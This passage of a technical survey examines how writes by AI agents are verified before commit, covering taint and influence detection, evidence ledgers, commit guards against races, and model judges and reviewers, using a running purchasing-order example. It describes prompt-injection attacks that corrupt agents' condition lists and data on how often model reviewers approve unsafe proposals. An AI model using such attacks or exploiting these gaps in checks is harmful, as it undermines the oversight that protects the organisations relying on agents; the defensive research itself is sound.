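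| Own benchmark | hand-written | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| Original tasks | learned | 35.6% | 9.1% |
| Original tasks | hand-written | 20.9% | 5.0% |

False rejections rise steeply on the original tasks. The developers attribute much of this to prompts such as "pay the bill in this file", where every sensitive value must come from an untrusted document. They argue that real users would usually state at least one of the values. But the equipment request cites a quote by number and leaves out the amount, so order C is closer to the bill prompt, and plenty of office work probably is too.

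The developers also acknowledge that the system won't reliably stop a forged invoice that looks like a real one except for the account number, because that number comes from the same place a legitimate one would.

### Testing for influence after the fact

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which checks for both copied text and influence on choices. It works on the log of a finished run, so as built it can find a bad write but can't prevent one.

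For each sensitive action, NeuroTaint traces which untrusted sources could have reached it, including sources that the agent stored in memory during an earlier session. It then looks for traces of each source in the action's arguments, beginning with the cheapest test:

1. Does a unique marker that NeuroTaint added to the source appear in the arguments?
2. Do the two texts share enough of the same characters in the same order?
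3. Are they close in meaning, according to a model that compares sentences?
4. Is any single passage of the source close in meaning, even if the whole document isn't?

If all four tests find nothing, NeuroTaint uses a counterfactual test. It replaces the source with a neutral placeholder, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have taken the same action. For the email about V7, the model would predict whether the agent would have chosen V7 without the email. The same model supplies the confidence figure for its prediction.

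Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted content should reach or influence a sensitive action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200. It detected 37 of the 40 scenarios that needed the counterfactual test. Most false alarms came from outputs on the same topic as the untrusted source, or from facts the model could already have known.

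They compared this with a detector based on FIDES, which found 108 of the 200 and raised 106 false alarms. The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because FIDES is meant to prevent bad calls, not to explain them afterward. This version also treated any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive action as evidence of influence. It reported nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may reflect its configuration more than its method.

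NeuroTaint's detection rate fell from 93.5% in the main test, where GPT-4.1 mini ran the agent, to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 ran it. The stronger model probably refused some attacks before they reached an action, and the scoring still counted those scenarios as influence that NeuroTaint should have detected.

### Evidence for stored facts

A fact that a model stores may later be the source for another write. If the drafting step saves the note "quote Q3 is for 1,200", a later step can copy that number exactly and correctly cite the note as its source, even if the number is wrong. The verifier therefore has to check the evidence for a fact when the model stores it.

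*No Trace, No Claim* proposes an *evidence contract* for models that query databases. The database saves each query result with a fingerprint, the version of the data it read, the operation that produced it, and whether the result is complete, exact or approximate. Every claim must cite the results it is based on, and a program checks whether those results support it.

It is easy to overlook that a query result is incomplete. In one run, a query matched 343 rows but returned only the first 100. The rows were real and the model counted them correctly, but it reported 100 as the total. In the purchasing department, the same mistake with a long list of orders would make the total far too low, and the budget check would then accept orders that the department couldn't afford. The prototype marks anything derived from a partial result as partial. The checker caught all 15 planted errors of this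 kind with the marking on and none with it off.

When the checker only recorded its verdicts, the model gave 220 answers in 282 test runs, and 21 of those answers contained an unsupported claim. When the checker removed such claims, 199 answers remained, all supported, but only about 55% of them were correct. The checker doesn't test whether a query answers the user's question, so a model can run the wrong query, report the result faithfully, and still pass. The checker also covers only claims about counts, values, entities and order.

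### When the evidence is withdrawn

A claim can also lose its support after the system has committed it. If the vendor withdraws quote Q3, claims that relied on it may be wrong, but some will still hold because they have other support.

Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, handle this in a ledger for research agents, where the evidence is mostly experimental results and the claims end up in a manuscript. Each claim has one or more *support sets*, and any complete set is enough to justify it. A claim can also have premises that it needs in every case. If $E$ is the evidence that the ledger currently accepts, $R$ the required premises and $S_1, \dots, S_n$ the support sets, the claim stands when

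$$R \subseteq E \quad\text{and}\quad S_i \subseteq E \text{ for at least one } i.$$

For example, the claim that the equipment costs 1,400 might be supported either by quote Q3 or by a price list together with a discount letter. The claim is still supported if the vendor withdraws Q3, but not once the discount also expires, because the price list alone doesn't establish that price.

When evidence changes, the ledger applies the change to a private copy, identifies the affected claims and decisions, checks eight invariants, and then commits or discards the new version. Among other things, the invariants and the permitted life cycle of each record require that a change takes effect completely or not at all, that it builds on the latest committed version, and that any tampering with the history is detectable. A claim's recorded status must also match the status the ledger computes from its evidence,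 and the ledger rejected all 100 test writes in which the two differed. A separate gate blocks the manuscript while it contains any statement that has lost its support.

In 815 synthetic revisions, the ledger invalidated exactly the claims that the answer key listed. A version with simple one-to-one links found only 20.5% of them. A method that flagged everything downstream of a change found them all, but it also flagged 30.3% of the claims that still had another complete support set. Kumar and colleagues generated both the cases and the answers, so they present these results as a check that the program matches its design.

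Their more useful experiment damaged the list of dependencies on purpose and counted how many invalid statements the gate then let through.

| Damage | Invalid statements let through |
|---|---|
| 5% of the true links missing | 17.2% |
| 10% of the true links missing | 24.2% |
| 10% false links | 23.4% |
| 30% false links | 61.2% |
| Every combined requirement split into separate links | 57.1% |

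Small gaps have large effects because a missing link can leave a claim and everything that depends on it unprotected. False links do harm by giving a claim a second support set that doesn't support it. The ledger can't detect missing or false links itself, and it reported no violations when nobody had registered a dependency.

They also replayed 13 real corrections from scientific software, but used a stand-in they had written rather than independent research agents. Speed is another limit, because the ledger rewrites its entire archive for each change. One revision took about 2 seconds with 10,000 groups of three records, and 65 seconds with 100,000.

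*MemTX* applies similar ideas to agent memory and adds a check before a record is committed. The model must report a confidence of at least 0.6, unless the record's source has an authority score of at least 0.9, as user input does. This is a weak test of evidence, since a model that misreads a quote can still be confident in its reading. *MemTX* describes the check as only the least resource-intensive of several defenses.

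The system also checks whether the record is currently valid, whether it conflicts with another record, and whether anything it derives from is about to be revoked. If two equally authoritative sources disagree, the system puts the new record in *quarantine* until a user decides. A quarantined record stays in the store, but ordinary reads don't return it. The system blocks any record that would republish private information to a wider group.

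When someone revokes a record, the repair depends on what the system had derived from it. Suppose the record is the price in quote Q3:

- The system revokes any belief based on the price, such as "this order fits the budget".
- It quarantines any summary that includes the price, so that the agent can rebuild the summary from what remains.
- It marks an action for compensation if the action is reversible.
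- It logs an irreversible action, such as an email to the vendor, as an effect that has already escaped.

Marking an action for compensation doesn't compensate for it. As with the research ledger, the repair covers only the derivations that somebody recorded.

The developers checked two invariants by machine. The first is that once a record is revoked, no record derived from it remains active. The second is that irreversible actions must wait while the memory contains unfinished drafts that the current transaction hasn't taken into account. In the highest risk tier, the memory must also contain at least one record that has passed every check, though the action doesn't have to rely on that record.

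The program explored every possible sequence of up to ten steps with four records and three simultaneous transactions, reaching 5,530,160 distinct states, and found no violations. To keep the search manageable, it included only two of the four risk tiers and two of the six record types. Ten thousand random sequences covered all the tiers and types. The checking exposed a real defect in which cancelling a transaction failed to invalidate some derived records. It did not cover larger combinations that the random sequences missed.

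The developers tested *MemTX* with language models on 60 tasks containing traps and 30 similar tasks without them, and later added 56 harder tasks. *MemTX* did better than all eight alternatives on four of the five models and tied with the best alternative on the strongest model. It was the only method that led to no harmful action on any model. The developers wrote the tasks around the failures that their system addresses and built most of the alternatives themselves from published descriptions. None of these runs used the highest risk tier, so they didn't test the stricter rule on irreversible actions.

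### An intact record, a correct derivation and a correct source

For a value such as order C's amount, a provenance log might serve as evidence that nobody has altered the record, that the value was derived as stated, or that the source is right. These are separate claims, but people sometimes cite a log as proof that a value is right. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such logs, distinguishes what influenced a result from what supports it. For example, a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. The survey treats protecting the log against changes as a separate matter.

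A hash chain, the series of linked fingerprints that protects Janus's log, addresses only the first of these. If the model typed 1,200 and the system logged it, the chain preserves 1,200 wherever the model got that number.

To check the derivation, the verifier has to fetch the value from the source again or repeat the calculation. This catches the 1,200, because quote Q3 contains 1,400. Kumar and colleagues make a similar distinction in their ledger, where a program can confirm that an experiment ran and produced a certain result but never marks the scientific conclusion as verified.

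The last claim needs evidence from outside the record. Suppose the vendor wrote 1,450 in a letter and a clerk entered 1,400 in quote Q3. An order for 1,400 would match its source exactly and have an intact log, but it would still be 50 too low. To find the mistake, someone would have to look at the letter or ask the vendor.

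## When the state changes between the model's reading and the commit

A source can go out of date between the model's reading and the commit. Suppose the drafting step now gets everything right. Order C goes to V7, the price of 1,400 comes from quote Q3, and the status is "draft". Existing commitments are 8,500, so the order will bring the total to 9,900. While the model spends half a minute writing the patch, somebody else changes the purchasing record.

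Consider two such changes:

- Another employee places order D for 200. Commitments rise to 8,700, and order C would bring them to 10,100, so the verifier must reject it.
- A clerk corrects the delivery note on order B. This has no bearing on order C, which should go through.

Programmers call this kind of problem a *race*, because the outcome depends on which write happens first. Races are an old problem in programs that share data, but models leave much more time for them. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, points out that a model's generation phase lasts seconds to minutes, while database theory assumes that a transaction holds its data steady for a short, limited time.

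### Three guards at the commit

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compare three guards that a system could apply at the commit. A *global guard* blocks the write if anything in the state has changed since the model read it. A *version guard* blocks the write only if the data that was read has changed, which it detects by comparing *version tokens*, numbers or hashes that identify a version of the data. A *commit predicate* is a safety condition that the system evaluates on the current state at the moment of the write, whether or not anything has changed. For order C, with $T$ as the current total, it might be

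$$T + 1400 \leq 10000 \ \land\ \text{V7 is active} \ \land\ \text{Q3 is still for } 1400.$$

| Guard | Order D for 200 arrives | Delivery note on order B changes |
|---|---|---|
| Global guard | blocks order C, correctly | blocks order C, needlessly |
| Version guard on the order list | blocks order C, correctly | blocks order C, needlessly |
| Commit predicate | blocks order C, correctly | commits order C, correctly |

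The second row assumes that the whole order list, including delivery notes, has one version number. If the notes were in a separate file, the version guard would let order C through after the clerk's correction. A guard that covered only what the model had read would miss order D, because the drafting step's contract includes the request, the vendors and the quote but not the other orders. The tokens therefore have to cover both what the model read and the data that the verifier's checks depend on.

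The commit predicate produces no errors in this table because it includes every condition that matters here. If the developer had left out the vendor's status, order C would have gone through even if somebody had suspended V7 in the meantime. A version guard on the vendor's record would have blocked it.

### Checking and writing in one step

Version guards come from *optimistic concurrency control*, a method that Kung and Robinson described in 1981. A transaction reads data without locking it, prepares its changes privately, and then checks whether the data it read has since changed. If it hasn't, the transaction commits its changes. Otherwise, the transaction starts again. The pessimistic alternative is to lock the data before reading it, which makes other writers wait. Locking the order list while a model generates its update would hold up every other purchase for half a minute.

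Validation only works if nothing can change between the check and the write. Suppose the verifier adds up the orders, gets 9,900, approves order C, and then sends a separate instruction to store it. Order D can still arrive in between. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* race. The database can close the gap by checking and writing in a single statement:

```sql
UPDATE departments
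SET committed = committed + 1400
WHERE name = 'Purchasing' AND committed + 1400 <= budget;
```

If another transaction is changing this row, PostgreSQL makes the statement wait, then tests the condition again on the new values. If order D was committed first, the statement changes no rows, which the program must treat as a refusal. Otherwise, the program adds order C in the same transaction.

This works because the running total is stored in one row that every purchase has to update. Without a stored total, two transactions that add orders C and D at the same time change no row in common, so a database that checks only for conflicting writes accepts both. Write skew can occur this way under *snapshot isolation*, in which each transaction reads from a fixed picture of the data.

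A *serializable* database gives the stronger guarantee that the result matches what the transactions would have produced by running one at a time in some sequence. Whichever of orders C and D ran first, the other would fail the budget check, so the database has to abort one of the two transactions. PostgreSQL does this by tracking which transactions read data that others are writing. The program then retries the aborted transaction, including its checks.

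But serializability covers only the reads inside the transaction. The model read the quote half a minute earlier, so the database has no record that order C depends on it. The verifier therefore has to read the quote again inside the transaction that writes the order.

### Working out what a model has read

An ordinary transaction does all its reading through the database, which can keep a list of what was read. An agent may read a file, search a folder, call a web service and recall something from an earlier step, and nobody knows in advance which of these it will do. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) recommends recording everything the agent receives through its task inputs and tool calls. This is cautious, but the agent may have ignored most of what is recorded, so a version guard will block more updates needlessly.

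A search result, like the budget rule, depends on which items exist. If an agent searches for orders from V7 and finds none, a new order from V7 makes that result out of date. Mraz and colleagues suggest treating an agent's searches like database queries that depend on a condition, so the system has to watch for new matches as well as changes to old ones.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records reads automatically for coding agents. To save time while a slow tool runs, the system guesses the agent's next tool calls and runs them early on private copies of the files. It records the version of every file a call reads and checks those versions again before using the result. If a file has changed, it discards the result and runs the call again. If it can't trace what a call depends on, it doesn't run the call early. An audit of 4,010 of these decisions found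 no wrongly accepted results. Files are a favorable setting, though, because an operating system can observe every read.

### What ShiftGuard measured

Zheng and colleagues built ShiftGuard, a test based on sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting an approved role. In one, a model reads that a data snapshot passed validation and proposes putting it into use. The proposal is still safe if somebody then updates an audit field, but not if the validation result changes to "failed".

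Each operation ran under eleven conditions. One had no complications, and the other ten were harmful and benign versions of five complications. The five were an outdated read, a change that wasn't visible yet, a timeout after a successful write, a partly completed operation, and a change somebody else made to the policy or the data.

Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, produced 3,456 proposals. The researchers saved these and replayed each one under every guard, so the models' randomness couldn't affect the comparison. They also ran scripted proposals, which always contained the correct action, on a real PostgreSQL database, and timed the competing change to land between the check and the write. Each guard faced 3,520 scripted trials, of which 1,600 contained a benign change.

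| Guard | Benign changes blocked | Unsafe writes | Safe completion, scripted | Safe completion, model proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Separate check before the write | 0% | 45.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
| Global guard | 100% | 0% | 29.0% | 34.1% |
| Version guard | 80% | 0% | 38.1% | 41.7% |
| Commit predicate | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 73.3% |

The first three columns come from the scripted trials. There, the separate check was no better than no guard, because the change always arrived just after the check ran. In a more realistic test, where other writers acted at random times, the separate check let through unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. A developer could easily miss a fault that rare in testing.

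The last three guards differ in safe completion only because of the benign changes. Each of their scripted scores also includes about 20 percentage points from harmful cases in which the guard blocked the write but the final state was valid anyway, for instance because the operation had already succeeded before a timeout. The 80% for the version guard is the share of benign changes that altered the record's version, which Zheng and colleagues set when they designed the test.

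In the random-timing test with sixteen other writers, the version guard needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when the share of benign changes was 10%, and 45.5% when it was 70%. At 70%, safe completion was 77.8% with the predicate, 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the global guard. A version guard is therefore reasonable for records that rarely change, but a poor choice for a busy order list.

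Speed is little reason to avoid any of these guards. In the scripted trials, the median time was 0.10 ms for the version guard, 0.19 ms for the predicate and 0.68 ms for a serializable transaction. The serializable transaction reached the same safe completion rate as the predicate, but it had to retry whenever the competing change altered the record.

A better model wouldn't have removed the need for a guard. Without one, 41.7% of the proposals from each model that never declined to act, including Gemma4-31B, were unsafe. The models' stated confidence distinguished safe proposals from unsafe ones about as well as chance, as one would expect when the model can't see the change that determines whether a proposal is safe.

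### Who keeps the version token

A version guard requires a record of which version the model read. One way to get this is to show the model the version number and have it include the number in its proposal. Zheng and colleagues found that this let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. When the runtime (the program that runs the model and its tools) kept the number itself, no unsafe writes got through.

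The failures happen when a model miscopies the version number. Suppose the order list is at version 17, but the model writes 18. Order D then arrives and raises the version to 18. The guard compares 18 with 18, detects no change, and commits order C, which takes the total over budget.

Phi-4-mini gave a different version number from the one it was shown in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions led to unsafe writes. Llama-3.2-3B, tested separately, had rates of 36.5% and 14.8%. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly and stayed at or below 1.1%. Stronger models would probably make this mistake less often, but the runtime already has the number, so there's little reason to depend on a model for it.

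### When the predicate leaves something out

The commit predicate's perfect score covers only dangers that somebody had written into it. To measure what happens otherwise, Zheng and colleagues removed one clause at a time and replayed the models' proposals:

| Missing clause | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|
| Policy allows the operation | 8.0% |
| The record is in the right condition for it | 6.4% |
| The effect hasn't already happened | 4.0% |
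| The record is intact | 0.0% |

In the scripted trials, the integrity clause served as a backup to the clause against repeating an effect. The two clauses caught the same cases, which is why the last row makes the integrity clause look unnecessary. When the researchers removed both, partly completed operations got through that either clause alone would have stopped. A developer who deletes a clause because no test fails without it may be removing a backup.

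Wrong clauses in the guard behaved much like missing ones. One version of it read the policy from a cache that was refreshed only occasionally, so it let through writes whose permission had just been revoked.

Zheng and colleagues then tried five dangers that no clause covered:

- the approval for a role expires;
- somebody puts a newer snapshot into use;
- another process starts replacing the same credential;
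- a new job starts to depend on a file that the model wants to delete;
- the quota for extra computing capacity runs out.

All five changes got past the predicate in every trial. The global guard and the runtime's version guard caught the first three, because those changes altered the record itself. Both guards missed the other two, which altered other tables. So a version guard, unlike a predicate, gives some protection against conditions that nobody thought of. A developer could combine the two by listing the changes known to be harmless, such as edits to delivery notes, and blocking the commit if anything else in the record has changed.

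The file deletion resembles the budget rule, because its safety depends on rows other than the one being changed. The researchers tested three ways of handling it, with 100 trials in each situation:

| Rule for deleting a file | Unsafe if a reference already exists | Unsafe if somebody is adding a reference at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Check only the file's own record | 100% | 100% |
| Also search for references | 0% | 100% |
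| Lock the file's record, then search | 0% | 0% |

On its own, a search for references can miss a new one, because the search may use a snapshot of the data taken just before that reference is committed. The lock prevents this because programs that add references have to take it too. Locking raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 ms. In the purchasing department, every program that places an order would lock the department's budget record before adding up the orders. A single program that skipped the lock could still cause an overspend.

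### What a model does after a block

Zheng and colleagues also tested how models respond when a guard stops a write that is no longer safe. In 1,839 such cases, they varied the notice and counted how often the model retried the same write.

| Notice to the model | Tried again |
|---|---|
| The version has changed, with data from a copy that may be out of date | 48.2% |
| The version has changed, with the current data | 26.6% |
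| A condition has failed, with the current data | 5.2% |
| This condition has failed, with the value that broke it | 1.6% |

The guard would block the repeated attempts too, so the notice affects wasted work more than safety. Most of the benefit came from supplying current data and saying that a condition had failed. Naming the condition reduced retries by another 3.6 points, less than the five-point difference the researchers had set in advance as meaningful.

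The two most effective notices both showed current data, so they don't suit a step that isn't allowed to read the budget. The experiment didn't test a notice that reports a failed condition without showing any data.

### Evidence, policy and authority

Orders and budgets are usually in one database, but a purchase can also depend on a vendor's certificate, the company's spending policy and a manager's permission. Any of these can change while the model works. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) extends serializability to all of them and calls the result *cognitive serializability*.

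They require a trusted program to record every input the model receives. In the strict version of their rule, there must be one moment $s$, after the system has secured all the inputs, at which each input $i$ still has the value $v_i$ that the model was given:

$$\text{current}_i(s) = v_i \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

The policy must also be the same one the model worked under, and every input must stay protected from changes until the commit is permanent. These requirements would block order C if someone edited the delivery note after the model read it.

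A weaker version allows inputs to change if the write is still acceptable under the current data and policy. It has to check all the current values together, because changes that are acceptable separately may not be acceptable in combination. Suppose the budget falls from 10,000 to 9,950 while the model is drafting order C. The total of 9,900 still fits. If instead another order for 80 arrives, the total rises to 9,980, which fits the original budget. But if both happen, the total of 9,980 exceeds the new budget of 9,950.

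He and Yu also distinguish between a document being unchanged and still being the right one to use. If the vendor replaces quote Q3 with Q4, Q3's text stays the same and its fingerprint still matches, but its price no longer applies. The system therefore has to check with the vendor that Q3 is still the current quote.

Permission can also change before the commit. Suppose the drafting step had permission when it started, but a manager revokes it just before the commit. The database account that performs the write still works, so the revocation alone does not stop the write. In ShiftGuard's scripted trials, a version that checked permission in a separate service before writing allowed unsafe writes in 9.1% of cases, because the revocation arrived between the check and the write.

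If the permissions are in the same database, the verifier can check and lock them in the transaction that writes the order. If they're elsewhere, He and Yu have the service that stores them reserve the permission for this exact write and keep it valid until the commit is permanent. The service may release the reservation only after proof that the write succeeded or can no longer happen. A timeout isn't proof, so a crash can leave a reservation in place indefinitely. He and Yu accept this because releasing the reservation too early could let an unauthorized write through.

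He and Yu tested a PostgreSQL prototype on 28 kinds of disruption, running each one 100 times. Ordinary serializable transactions committed the write in every run in which authority had been revoked. He and Yu report that their prototype handled all 28 kinds correctly, but one result contradicts their own explanation. In that case, an order for 60 units arrives when the existing exposure is 45 and the limit is 80. They correctly explain that this is a violation, since the total would be 105, but their results list the order as correctly admitted. Either the prototype admitted an order it should have rejected or the paper misreports the case, so their claim about all 28 needs checking.

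Commits took an average of 3.22 ms longer. When 20% of transactions had inputs that changed, the strict version committed 80.1% of all transactions and the weaker version 92.8%. The workers in these tests simulated a model's delays, and He and Yu chose which changes to inject. Their guarantee depends on recording every relevant input. If an agent learns something through an unrecorded channel, the system may commit the write without checking it.

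### Races among several agents

With several agents at work, a change can come from a colleague working on the same task. Khan lists five kinds of failure:

- **Stale generation:** one agent reads a value, another changes it, and the first then commits work based on the old value.
- **Phantom tool:** an agent plans to use a tool that somebody removes before the agent calls it.
- **Causal cascade:** an agent builds on another's work, the system cancels that work, and the dependent result remains.
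- **Tool-effect reordering:** an agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended.
- **Split view:** two agents read different values of the same item from separate copies of the data.

Stale generation has a precise definition. If operation $i$ reads an item that operation $j$, by a different agent, writes, it occurs when

$$\text{read}_i < \text{write}_j < \text{write}_i$$

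and the value that $i$ read differs from the value that $j$ wrote. Like a version guard, this definition also covers harmless changes. Khan measured how often a flagged change would have altered the agent's decision, and the answer ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the agent's role.

In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of cases on three kinds of task. Khan designed two of the three to produce very low and very high rates, so the figures show how much the rate depends on the task but don't measure how common the problem is. He also reproduced a real case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, in which one update silently overwrote another.

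Preventing stale generation added less overhead than people often assume. An optimistic method used about 8% more tokens on one kind of task. Locking raised costs to at most 1.6 times the unprotected level with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Mraz and colleagues looked at coding, where agents often split a task and work in parallel. In their example, one agent removes an outdated setting from a software library while others update the code that uses it. Two of the others edit the same test file, and one version overwrites the other. The tests still pass, but they no longer check what they should. One of these two agents also relies on an attribute that the first agent deleted, even though it started after the first agent had finished. Running the tasks in the planned order doesn't help because the plan doesn't include that dependency.

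The researchers ran this task five times in each setup with a plan written by a person. Running one step at a time produced no errors. Running agents in parallel, with only the planned order of tasks enforced, took about 40% less time but broke data dependencies. A revised plan that also put conflicting reads and writes in order succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running one step at a time. The researchers had to let the original plan fail and then give it back to the planning model to get this revision.

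A check at the commit is still needed even when agents can see the current state. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) describes a team of three agents with a shared limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs of the first setup, and in four of five when the agents could see the current count. When the program that runs the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, no run exceeded the limit. Five runs per setup is a small sample, but the last result follows from enforcing the limit.

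### When two steps can change places

Some steps can't interfere with each other, and a system that can identify them in advance can run them in whichever order is convenient. Bai and Cai use the read and write regions in PatchOptic's contracts for this. Two regions are separate, written $S \perp T$, if they share no location and neither contains a location that lies inside the other. Steps $A$ and $B$ in the same phase pass the test if

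$$W_A \perp W_B, \qquad R_A \perp W_B, \qquad R_B \perp W_A.$$

They write to different places, and neither reads what the other writes. The patch-source regions need no separate condition because they lie inside the read regions.

The table applies the test to the step that drafts order C for 1,400, paired with each of three other steps.

| Other step | Overlap with drafting order C | May they change places? |
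|---|---|---|
| Edit the delivery note on order B | none | yes |
| Suspend vendor V7 | writes a vendor record that the drafting step reads | no |
| Draft order D for 200 | both orders count toward the budget | no |

The two drafting steps satisfy all three conditions on regions, because they write to `/orders/C` and `/orders/D` and neither reads the other's order. But the verifier accepts whichever comes first and rejects the other, so the order of the steps changes the result. Bai and Cai therefore also require that the data used in each step's checks be separate from what the other step writes. Their program does not certify a pair if an invariant depends on data in both write regions. The developer must declare precisely which data each invariant depends on. If the budget rule's declaration covered everything under `/orders`, instead of only amounts and statuses, the program would not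 certify the harmless edit to the delivery note either.

If every pair of steps in a group passes the test, every order gives the same final state. Five steps have 120 possible orders but only 10 pairs to test.

This guarantee also assumes that each step runs exactly once, without retries or rollbacks, has no effects outside its declared writes, and always produces the same patch from the same view. Live models often produce different patches from the same view, so the result applies to fixed patches or to an idealized model. Regions must also stay the same throughout the phase, so the program does not certify a pair if either region depends on the data, as "every order whose status is draft" does. Adding or removing an array item counts as a write to the whole array, because it shifts the positions of other items.

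When the test can't certify a pair of steps, PatchOptic can keep their original sequence or try both sequences on copies of the current document, using fixed patches. If the results are identical, PatchOptic may swap the steps for that document only. With orders C and D, the two trials would leave different orders in the record, so PatchOptic would have to keep the original sequence.

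## Using models and people to judge what rules cannot

Order C can pass every check so far and still be the wrong purchase. Suppose the request asks for a printer that takes A3 paper, but quote Q3 is for one that takes only A4. Nobody wrote an invariant about paper sizes, and whether the order meets the request depends on what the text of the request and the quote means.

### Gates and judges

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) define a *gate* as a check made with ordinary program logic, such as comparing a value with a list or running a test suite. A *judge* is a call to a model with one question that such logic cannot settle. The surrounding program enforces the judge's verdict, so the verdict is binding without any assumption that the model is reliable. A person can also serve as the judge.

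For order C, the question could be "Does the item in quote Q3 meet every requirement in the request?" The judge needs only the request and the quote. It should be allowed to answer "can't tell", which the verifier treats like any other unknown result. "Is this a good order?" would be a worse question, because the judge would first have to decide what "good" means.

A gate always gives the same result for the same input, but as Afoud and Wu point out, that result can still be wrong. The budget rule that counted cancelled orders made the same error every time. In one of Afoud and Wu's tests, an agent answering a four-step question about an explorer got the second step wrong, which made the third wrong too. Every gate passed both answers because they were of the expected type and appeared in a source document.

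The design runs the gates first and calls a judge only on what they pass. In a pilot of 47 runs with a small Llama model, the gates made 24 rejections, eight of which led to a different answer that then passed. The judges made three rejections, one of which led to a new answer. In that case, the agent had submitted a placeholder as its answer, which three lines of code could have caught. Another judge rejected all five plans it reviewed because they couldn't guarantee what a later search would return, which no plan can do.

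The pilot used only five questions, so these counts are weak evidence about judges in general. In less controlled runs with larger models, agents gave fluent answers that their evidence didn't support, and the judge rejected some that every gate had passed. When a judge keeps catching the same kind of error, Afoud and Wu recommend adding a gate for it and keeping the judge for questions of meaning. If paper sizes keep causing errors, the purchasing department could add a field for them to the request form and use code to compare it with the quote.

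### Code and a model check the same decisions

A model can also turn a request into conditions for a program to check. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on invented business requests, each with two mandatory requirements. One model read the request and passed instructions to two workers, and another merged their proposals into a final decision. In some versions, the first model also quoted each requirement exactly and added a condition that a program could evaluate. The program checked the final decision against these conditions, allowed one repair if it failed, and refused to commit it if it still failed.

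In 61 cases, the merged decision broke a requirement after an attacker's text had reached a worker or the merging model. The program flagged 78.7% of these decisions, and a model with the same information flagged 59.0%. On 28 correct decisions from runs without an attacker, the program's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points lower than the model's. All the models were copies of Qwen3-8B, and a stronger checking model might have narrowed the gap.

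The results for the 48 tasks without an attack show how the checks affected what the system committed:

| Check on the final decision | Correct commit | Commit that broke a requirement | No commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Model | 35.4% | 18.8% | 45.8% |
| Program, conditions written by a model | 47.9% | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| Program, correct conditions supplied | 60.4% | 0% | 39.6% |

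Both kinds of check worked mostly by refusing, rather than by producing better decisions. The last two rows show that the program's remaining mistakes came from the conditions it was given, often because the first model had recorded a preference as a requirement or recorded a requirement incorrectly.

Coded checking didn't help the other two main models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. Their unchecked decisions rarely broke a requirement, and the coded check made the results slightly worse because it enforced wrong conditions. The rate of bad commits rose from 2.8% to 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and from 8.3% to 16.7% with gemma-4-12b. Chen and colleagues didn't test these differences for significance.

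The program also signed the list of conditions so that nobody could alter it unnoticed on its way between the models. When an attacker altered the list, Qwen's system broke the requirements in 79.2% of runs without the signature. With the signature, it broke them in none, because the system refused to act on the altered list. But a single line planted in the text that the first model read raised the rate of bad commits with signed lists from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen, and from 16.7% to 97.2% for gemma. In all of these bad commits, the list was already corrupted when the program signed it.

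Extra coded checks before signing blocked all the bad commits that the planted line had caused, but they also refused between 11.1% and 45.8% of ordinary requests. The test was also easy, because some of the phrases the checks searched for came from the attack templates.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

If one judge is unreliable, a developer might add a second and require both to approve. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same errors:

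$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad orders and their mistakes are independent, both miss $0.10 \times 0.10 = 1\%$ of bad orders, or 10 out of 1,000. If the second reviewer misses everything the first misses, both miss $0.10 \times 1 = 10\%$, or 100 out of 1,000, which is no better than one reviewer. Two models that look up V9 in the same outdated vendor list are close to the second case.

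*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* measured this effect in 2,880 simulated scenarios with faults such as outdated copies and half-finished updates. Two small models reviewed proposed actions, using either a source that drew on the same upstream data the proposing model had read or a separately updated copy.

| Reviewer | Data | Accuracy | Unsafe proposals approved | Safe proposals rejected |
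|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | shared source | 60.1% | 75.0% | 12.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | shared source | 54.4% | 63.6% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | separate copy | 68.7% | 37.3% | 26.5% |
| Phi-4-mini | separate copy | 53.7% | 25.4% | 62.8% |

None of these is a good reviewer. Phi approved the fewest unsafe proposals when it used the separate copy, but it also rejected most of the safe ones.

The next table shows how often two reviews both approved an unsafe proposal. The first review always used the shared source.

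| | Second review uses the shared source | Second review uses the separate copy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the data helped much more than changing the model. If Qwen and Phi had made independent mistakes on the shared source, both would have approved about 48% of the unsafe proposals ($0.750 \times 0.636$). Both actually approved 62.9%, almost the same as Phi's 63.6% alone, so adding Qwen's vote blocked very few more unsafe proposals.

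A separate source helps only if it is correct and the reviewer can interpret it. When every source was outdated, two different models with different sources still approved 41.4% of unsafe proposals. In another test, on financial questions, the separate source didn't help, because the reviewers couldn't reliably judge the answers from either source.

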